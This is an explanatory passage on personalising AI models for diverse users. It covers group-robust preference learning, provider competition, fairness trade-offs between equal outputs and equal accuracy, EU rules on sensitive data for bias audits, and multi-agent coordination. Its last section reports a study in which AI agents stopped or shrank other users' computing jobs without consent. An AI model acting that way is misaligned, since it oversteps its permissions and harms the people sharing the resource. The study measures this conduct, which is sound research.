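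The guarantee does not even cover the whole population unless the list includes a group containing everyone. Suppose three equally common types of user all value response 1 at 1 and response 2 at 0. One group contains types 1 and 2, and the other contains types 2 and 3. A policy that gives response 1 only to type 2 has a distortion of 2 in each group but 3 overall, because type 2 counts towards both groups' averages. Adding a group for everyone solves this problem with little downside.

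### Coffee and blue skies

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people scored four coffees from 1 to 5. They used 375 respondents to choose the groups and the other 3,369 for the experiment. The six groups were everyone, three subgroups whose tastes ran against the overall pattern (people aged 45 and over, women, and people with little coffee expertise), parents, and people who work from home. Each training respondent supplied one simulated comparison, in which the higher-rated coffee won. The researchers measured welfare with other respondents' ratings.

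The second experiment used synthetic ratings of six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, scored each answer once as each of 16 characters, who differed in age, education, technical background and taste in writing. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group in each test. A value of 1 means the policy matches the group's best fixed policy.

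| Method | Coffee | Synthetic ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone as the only group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained uniform choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

GLHF had lower distortion than Nash learning in all six groups in both experiments. The difference in how the two methods chose their pairs hardly matters, because GLHF's results were still 1.09 and 1.10 when it used random pairs, as Nash learning did. The coffee experiment also shows a drawback of training one policy for everyone. As the researchers relaxed the KL limit, Nash learning's results improved for the population on average but worsened for older people, women and novices.

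Choosing a coffee uniformly at random came within 0.04 of GLHF for the worst-served group, so most of GLHF's advantage over Nash learning came from avoiding harm that Nash learning had caused. The uniform choice did so well partly because of the KL limit. At its main setting, the limit prevented any policy, including each group's best fixed policy, from serving one coffee more than about 73% of the time. The uniform choice did badly on the synthetic ratings mainly because two of the six answers were wrong.

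The synthetic test also suits GLHF unusually well. The researchers shuffled the ratings within each character, so lasting differences between simulated users came only from the four traits that defined the characters. The groups were based on three of those traits. Real people who share these traits would differ in many other ways.

The guarantees do not explain the good results. For about 3,000 comparisons, the formula limits a fixed policy's winning margin to 0.85 in the whole population. For the over-45s, the limit is above 1, which rules out nothing. The bound on distortion is infinite when choices follow the ratings perfectly, as the simulated choices did. When noise was added to the choices with $\kappa = 4$, GLHF's worst-group distortion was 1.09 for coffee and 1.06 for the synthetic ratings, far below the theoretical limit of 2.07.

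The size of the gains depends on how one converts ratings into welfare. The researchers set the lowest rating to zero and treated every step up as equally valuable to everyone. On this scale, if a policy delivers 0.50 and the best possible is 0.54, distortion is 1.08. If the worst coffee were worth 0.5 instead of zero, the same policies would deliver 1.00 and 1.04, and distortion would be 1.04.

GLHF would be much harder to use for a chatbot, because it learns about one prompt with a short list of fixed responses and cannot apply what it learns to a new prompt. The developer must also name the groups in advance and know each user's memberships whenever the policy responds, whereas PAFO needs no group labels after training. Brodkey and colleagues did not compare GLHF with other methods that use group membership. An obvious alternative is a separate policy for each combination of groups. This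 might have worked nearly as well in the coffee experiment, which had at most 32 combinations, or roughly 95 training respondents for each.

### When providers compete for users

GLHF assumes a developer who wants to serve every group. A company might instead want its chatbot to steer users towards its own products. Collina, Goel and colleagues asked in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) whether competition could protect a user from such companies. Their example is a doctor who consults chatbots sponsored by drug manufacturers. Each manufacturer wants patients to get good treatment but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. If every drug has one manufacturer and all of them take part, these biases cancel out in the average, which leaves only the interest in good treatment. A weighted combination of the manufacturers' goals therefore matches the doctor's goals, even though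 no single manufacturer's goals do.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extended this to many users with different goals. They make three main assumptions:

- Each provider commits to how its chatbot will behave. Every user then picks the chatbot that serves them best and makes the best possible use of its answers.
- A provider's interests are a sum of separate interests in what each user does. Let $F_{ji}$ be provider $j$'s interest in user $i$'s action and $\lambda_{ji}$ the importance that the provider gives it.
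- Each user's welfare is approximately a combination of the providers' interests in that user, $u_i \approx \sum_j w_{ji}F_{ji} + c_i$, with no negative weights.

If providers can personalise their chatbots, every user does nearly as well in any equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned provider that has only the information common to all the providers. In an equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing only its own chatbots. Suppose one user were doing much worse than this. Any provider could win that user over by offering them the ideal chatbot, without changing anything for other users. The user's welfare is a weighted sum of the providers' interests, so if the user would gain, at least one provider would gain too. That provider could make the offer itself, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

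This argument fails if each provider must offer the same chatbot to everyone, as with a model that anyone can download. Collina and colleagues describe two providers and two users who have the same goals and information. Each provider wants to inform one user but cares more about keeping the other uninformed, and the providers disagree about which user to inform. Anything useful to one user would be useful to both, so both providers can end up releasing chatbots that reveal nothing. If the providers could personalise their chatbots, each user would get full information.

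Even with personalisation, the guarantee is weaker for users who matter little to providers. If the second assumption holds only up to an error $\varepsilon_P$, a user can lose up to $2\varepsilon_P\sum_j w_{ji}/\lambda_{ji}$ of welfare, which is large when the providers the user depends on give that user little importance. The guarantee also requires users to be able to tell which chatbot serves them best.

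### Which groups are hardest to serve

To test the third assumption, Collina and colleagues treated demographic groups as users and language models as providers. They used OpinionQA, a dataset built from American opinion polls for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). They measured a group's welfare from an answer as the share of its members who gave that answer, then looked for the combination of models that best reproduced each group's opinions.

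Combinations of models fitted the groups better than the best single model did, and the fit improved as more models became available. People who called themselves very conservative had the largest error of any ideological group on questions from both 2017 and 2021. Protestants were the hardest religious group to match in 2017, and agnostics were the hardest in 2021. People earning $100,000 or more were the hardest income group to match in 2021. The hardest groups had errors 5% to 20% above the average for their category. Mormon and Jewish respondents depended heavily on a few models, so they could lose the most if the provider of one of those models left the market.

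These results come from the nine language models that Santurkar and colleagues studied. None was newer than text-davinci-003, so the order of the groups may be different today. The models came from only two companies, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and models from the same company are not independent competitors. A model's survey answers may also have little to do with its developer's commercial interests. The test measured average error, but the theorem requires a small error for every question and answer, so a good average fit does not show that competition would protect any of these groups.

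## Deciding what a personalised model may vary between groups

If two groups want different things, a model that gives every user what they want will treat the groups differently on average. Some people object to that difference even when every user is satisfied. Better training cannot resolve this objection, so a developer has to decide which differences between groups are acceptable.

### Equal outputs and equal accuracy

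Suppose a chatbot has equal numbers of northern and southern users, and 80% of northerners and 30% of southerners want short answers, while everyone else wants long ones. A perfectly personalised chatbot gives short answers at those rates, so its output correlates with region even if it has no data on where anyone lives.

Now suppose a rule requires the same proportion $q$ of short answers in both regions. At least $|0.8-q|$ of northerners and $|q-0.3|$ of southerners must then get the wrong length. As a share of all users, that is at least

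$$\tfrac12\big(|0.8-q| + |q-0.3|\big) \ge 0.25.$$

More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes that the chatbot knows every user's preference. Any rate between 30% and 80% can achieve the minimum of 25%, so the choice within that range only affects how the errors are split between the regions. At 55%, a quarter of each region gets the wrong length, while at 80%, half of southerners and no northerners do.

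Suppose one group makes up a share $\eta$ of users and the two groups want short answers at rates $a$ and $b$. If both groups must get short answers at the same rate, the smallest possible share of users who get the wrong length is $\min(\eta, 1-\eta)\,|a-b|$. When southerners are 10% of users, giving everyone short answers at the northerners' rate of 80% achieves this minimum. Only 5% of users then get the wrong length, but all of them are southerners. A developer who equalises outputs with the fewest total errors therefore makes the minority adapt to the majority.

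Equal accuracy does not conflict with personalisation in this way, as the table shows.

| Information used | Policy | Short answers: north | Short answers: south | Right length: north | Right length: south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each user's preference | Follow it | 80% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Each user's preference | Equalise rates at 55% | 55% | 55% | 75% | 75% |
| None | Short for everyone | 100% | 100% | 80% | 30% |
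| Region only | Short in the north, long in the south | 100% | 0% | 80% | 70% |

Following each user's preference produces a 50-point gap in outputs between the two regions but no gap in accuracy. Giving everyone short answers removes the gap in outputs but produces a 50-point gap in accuracy. Following each user's preference also meets a narrower standard of equal treatment, because users who want the same length get it equally often in both regions.

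Real demographic groups usually differ less than this. If a trait explained 5% of the variation, as gender does in one of the strongest links in PRISM, and the two groups were the same size, about 61% of one group and 39% of the other would want short answers. Giving both groups short answers at the same rate would then give at least 11% of users the wrong length.

### Advice, quality and taste

Few people would mind if a model gave northerners shorter answers. But suppose it advises men and women on what salary to ask for. If women had given higher ratings to cautious advice, a model fitted to their preferences would tell them to ask for less than equally qualified men. Its users might all be satisfied, partly because they would not see the advice others got. The women's caution might be a response to how employers had treated women who asked for more. In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun,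 Liu and Parkes (2019) consider parity appropriate in areas such as hiring and sentencing, where unequal treatment or results may amount to wrongful discrimination.

They argue that medicine aims instead to do the best for each patient and to harm none. In their example, the same features predict opposite outcomes in two groups, one with 604 training examples and the other with 600. A pooled classifier ignores group membership but still favours the larger group, adopting its pattern because of those four extra examples. It is wrong 33% of the time for that group and 67% of the time for the other. Requiring equal accuracy without using group membership makes it wrong 50% of the time for both. Training a separate classifier for each group reduces the error rate to 33% for both.

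A shared chatbot also has to adopt somebody's defaults. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that answered questions using web searches. When asked what a wedding looks like, it favoured Western and especially American references. Giving everyone that answer avoids classifying users, but it treats American customs as the standard for people who don't share them.

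The salary and wedding examples differ in how much the user's preference should decide. People are the best judges of which length, tone and cultural references suit them. But a sensible salary target depends on facts about the job and the applicant, so a lower figure isn't good advice just because the applicant likes it. A reasonable starting rule is that preferences may change how a model presents an answer, while only relevant facts may change its substance. The boundary isn't always clear. For example, a short answer about a drug might leave out a side effect that a long one would mention. The Stanford chapter also considers the stakes, giving priority to fair outcomes in areas such as hiring, credit and health care, and to personal autonomy in entertainment and shopping.

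### Sensitive and permitted attributes

Choi and colleagues' distinction between sensitive and permitted attributes can also serve as a moral rule, under which a model may adapt to a permitted attribute, such as age, but not to a sensitive one, such as gender.

A lesson on fractions shows why this rule is appealing. An AI tutor should use simpler language for a nine-year-old than for a sixteen-year-old. But even if girls in the training data tended to choose easier problems, the tutor should not give girls easier problems than boys, since that would limit what girls learn.

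Whether an attribute is acceptable seems to depend on what the model uses it for, so a fixed list of permitted attributes will not be enough. A 50-year-old who returns to education could reasonably object to getting slower explanations because of their age. In a biology lesson about puberty, a student's sex may be relevant to the answer. Choi and colleagues list age as a protected characteristic alongside race and sex, then use it as their example of a permitted attribute.

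In the fractions lesson, age is mainly a stand-in for what the student already understands. The tutor could find that out by asking a few questions, which would also help it teach an advanced nine-year-old or an adult who had forgotten the basics. Developers can often avoid using a demographic trait by measuring what they wanted the trait to predict.

Differences between groups may remain even then. Suppose 60% of girls and 40% of boys ask to see a worked example before trying a problem, and the tutor does what each student asks. Girls will see more worked examples, although a girl and a boy who make the same request get the same lesson. Choi and colleagues' constraints would allow this, because they equalise how well the model predicts each group's choices, not what each group receives. But if students learn more by trying the problem first, the tutor will teach girls less effectively than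 boys while satisfying both equally well. A school could not detect this from preference data and would need to compare test results.

### Testing whether a group label helps

Even when a group label is acceptable in principle, using it may not benefit every group. Ustun and colleagues propose two conditions. Let $R_g(h)$ be the error rate of model $h$ for group $g$, let $h_0$ be a model trained without labels, and let $h_g$ be the model that group $g$ gets when it reports its label. For all groups $g$ and $g'$,

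$$R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_0), \qquad R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_{g'}).$$

In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) define a fair use of group attributes by two conditions. The first, rationality, requires that no group does worse than it would without the group label. The second, envy-freeness, requires that no group would do better with another group's model. If a model fails either condition, members of some group would get better predictions on average by withholding their label or lying about it.

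To test a reward model, a developer can train one version with group labels and one without, then compare their accuracy for each group on new raters. To test for envy, the developer can check whether the version with labels predicts a group's preferences more accurately when given another group's label. With six groups, the first test takes 6 comparisons and the second takes 30, because each group is tested with five other labels.

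Suriyakumar and colleagues use a toy example of 101 patients to show how adding group labels to a model can harm a group. All the young men and older women have a disease, and none of the young women or older men do. Without age or sex as inputs, the best model predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 errors. A model with one adjustment for age and one for sex makes only 24 errors, but it misclassifies all 24 young women, whom the first model classified correctly, because it cannot represent how the effect of age depends on sex. A reward model that adds a separate adjustment for each trait could fail in the same way.

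They then tested models on six clinical datasets. With the standard method, a logistic regression with separate adjustments for each attribute, at least one group had a significantly higher error rate than it should have on at least four of the six. Training a separate model for each group removed these violations in some datasets and created new ones in others. No method avoided violations on all six datasets.

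In a case study of deaths among patients with acute kidney injury, adding sex and race to the model reduced the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men in the "other" racial category. Men in that category would have had an error rate 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race. These estimates are uncertain because the test set had only about 400 patients, divided into six groups. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend using race for prediction only where there is evidence of a benefit. They still support collecting race data to measure performance, provided that developers tell patients the purpose.

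A developer can keep a group label unless a test shows harm, or drop it unless a test shows a gain. The choice matters when groups are small, because the first rule will often keep a label only because the group is too small for the test to detect harm. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe a test for harm, but the hypotheses printed in their paper are those of a test for gain. For sensitive traits, a test for gain seems better, because people are giving up private information in return for the promised benefit.

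The regional policy in the table above meets both conditions. Compared with giving everyone short answers, it keeps accuracy at 80% for northerners and raises it from 30% to 70% for southerners. Each group would do worse under the other's policy. However, the 30% of southerners who want short answers no longer get them, although any of them could by claiming to be a northerner.

Envy-freeness is stricter when it applies to individuals, as in *Envy-Free Classification* (2018). The regional policy fails this test for 20% of northerners and 30% of southerners. *Harm Ratio* (Ebadian, Freeman and Shah, 2024) points out that envy has no meaning when everyone shares one outcome, so a policy of giving everyone short answers would pass. Envy-freeness can therefore help to judge a personalised model, but it cannot show whether a shared model neglects a minority.

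### When the model guesses the group

Many users never state their traits, but a chatbot can infer them from users' names, dialects or what they talk about. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues warn that assumptions based on demographics or location can amount to profiling people without their consent. They consider profiling more likely when a model learns traits indirectly than when users state them. Users also have little chance to correct guesses they cannot see.

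Suppose the chatbot infers a user's region correctly 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the length users want. If it follows the regional policy, 68% of northerners and 62% of southerners get the right length. More northerners (80%) got the right length when everyone got short answers, so the inferred label fails the first condition even though the true label passed. The chatbot gives short answers to 80% of northerners and 20% of southerners, close to the rates under perfect personalisation. An auditor who checked only those rates could miss that 35% of users get the wrong length.

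Language models may also rely too heavily on personal details. Zhang, Liu and August found that models judged far more facts about a user relevant to a prompt than human raters did, although their study did not measure stereotyping directly. Mire and colleagues' dialect tests suggest that a model can treat groups differently even without guessing anyone's traits.

Asking users what they prefer can quickly make a regional label unnecessary. Suppose users choose between a short and a long answer, and their choice matches their lasting preference 90% of the time. After one choice, a southerner who picked the short answer has a 79% chance of preferring short answers. A northerner who picked the long answer has a 31% chance of preferring short ones. In both cases, the best prediction matches the user's choice, even though it goes against the regional pattern.

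Asking users for their preferences makes work for them, and some groups may have to do more of it. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues note that minority communities may need to change a system's defaults more often. A developer could reduce this work by using a trait that users volunteer to make a first guess at their preferences, showing users what the model assumes about them, and dropping the trait once their own choices give enough information. The developer would still need an audit to find out whether this helps each group, and the audit may require sensitive data.

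### What EU law allows

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, made such audits easier by amending the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act already let providers of systems classed as high-risk process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, which should include reward models for general chatbots.

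The permission covers the "special categories" of data defined in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). These include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, according to the annotated text of the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*. Sex and age are not on the list, so only the ordinary rules on personal data apply to them.

For AI systems that are not high-risk, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A regional difference in answer length would probably not qualify, but worse medical advice for one ethnic group could. Developers must also meet several conditions:

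- The processing is strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and no other party receives the data.
- The developer deletes the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
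- Written records explain why the processing was necessary.

Language models can imitate demographic groups inaccurately, so a developer may be able to justify collecting real ratings instead of synthetic ones. The ban on sharing the data could make independent audits harder.

Article 4a does not require developers of other AI systems to look for bias. Its permission covers only detecting and correcting bias, so tailoring a chatbot's answers to a user's religion would need another legal basis, such as explicit consent. Using ethnicity temporarily in training under a parity constraint fits the wording better than using a reward model that needs each user's ethnicity whenever it scores a response.

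The EU's data protection authorities recommended in a joint opinion of January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary and have a clearly defined scope, according to the National Law Review. The rules may change again, because a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process on 1 July, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Effects on people other than the user

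In the cases discussed so far, an answer affects only the user who receives it. The Stanford chapter gives a counterexample, an assistant that helps academics review papers. If it learns each reviewer's style, it will help harsh reviewers write harsh reviews more efficiently. If some of them are harsher towards authors from certain institutions, it will amplify that bias too. The authors can suffer even if all the reviewers are satisfied and equally well served.

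The chapter uses the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between preferences about one's own life and "nosy" preferences about other people's. It recommends respecting users' preferences by default and overriding them in a few cases, such as when they would seriously harm third parties, were formed under fatigue or manipulation, or lead to choices that are harmless individually but damaging when many people make them. Users whose preferences are overridden should get an explanation and a way to appeal. Overriding is risky because the "community standard" that replaces a user's preference may be the dominant group's taste. A ban on helping with harassment is therefore easier to defend than a requirement that every review have the same tone.

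Some effects are visible only across a whole society. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues worry that models that adapt to users' opinions will reinforce their existing beliefs and increase polarisation. They base this partly on experience with social media, so it is more a plausible risk than a measured effect of personalised chatbots. They propose a tiered system of governance that would allow personalisation within limits, but they leave open who should set the limits. These could include a shared safety model, to guard against the loss of safety that Dong and colleagues observed.

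Users can also compete for the same resource. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of AI agents, each serving one user, with a single agent serving everybody. The tasks included sharing a computing budget, scheduling patients at a clinic and placing a group food order. In the computing budget task, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a single agent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

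Some agents advanced their own users' interests at others' expense. In the computing task, agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, so a developer who looked only at the total might have approved of the interference.

Conflict between users was only part of the problem. In the group bookings and food orders, one user made a special request. The agent placing the order had nearly always been sent this request, but had it in its working context in only 47% to 67% of cases when it ordered. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 62%, compared with 46% and 30% without it. In the clinic, better instructions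 raised the teams' success above the single agent's.

These agents differed in whose requests they received, not in a learned model of each user's tastes, and the experiments did not compare demographic groups. But the experiments show that serving each user well separately may not produce a good result for all of them. In the earlier examples, personalisation could satisfy everyone because one user's response did not affect another's. When users share a budget or a calendar, a developer also needs a rule for dividing it and has to check which users lose under that rule.
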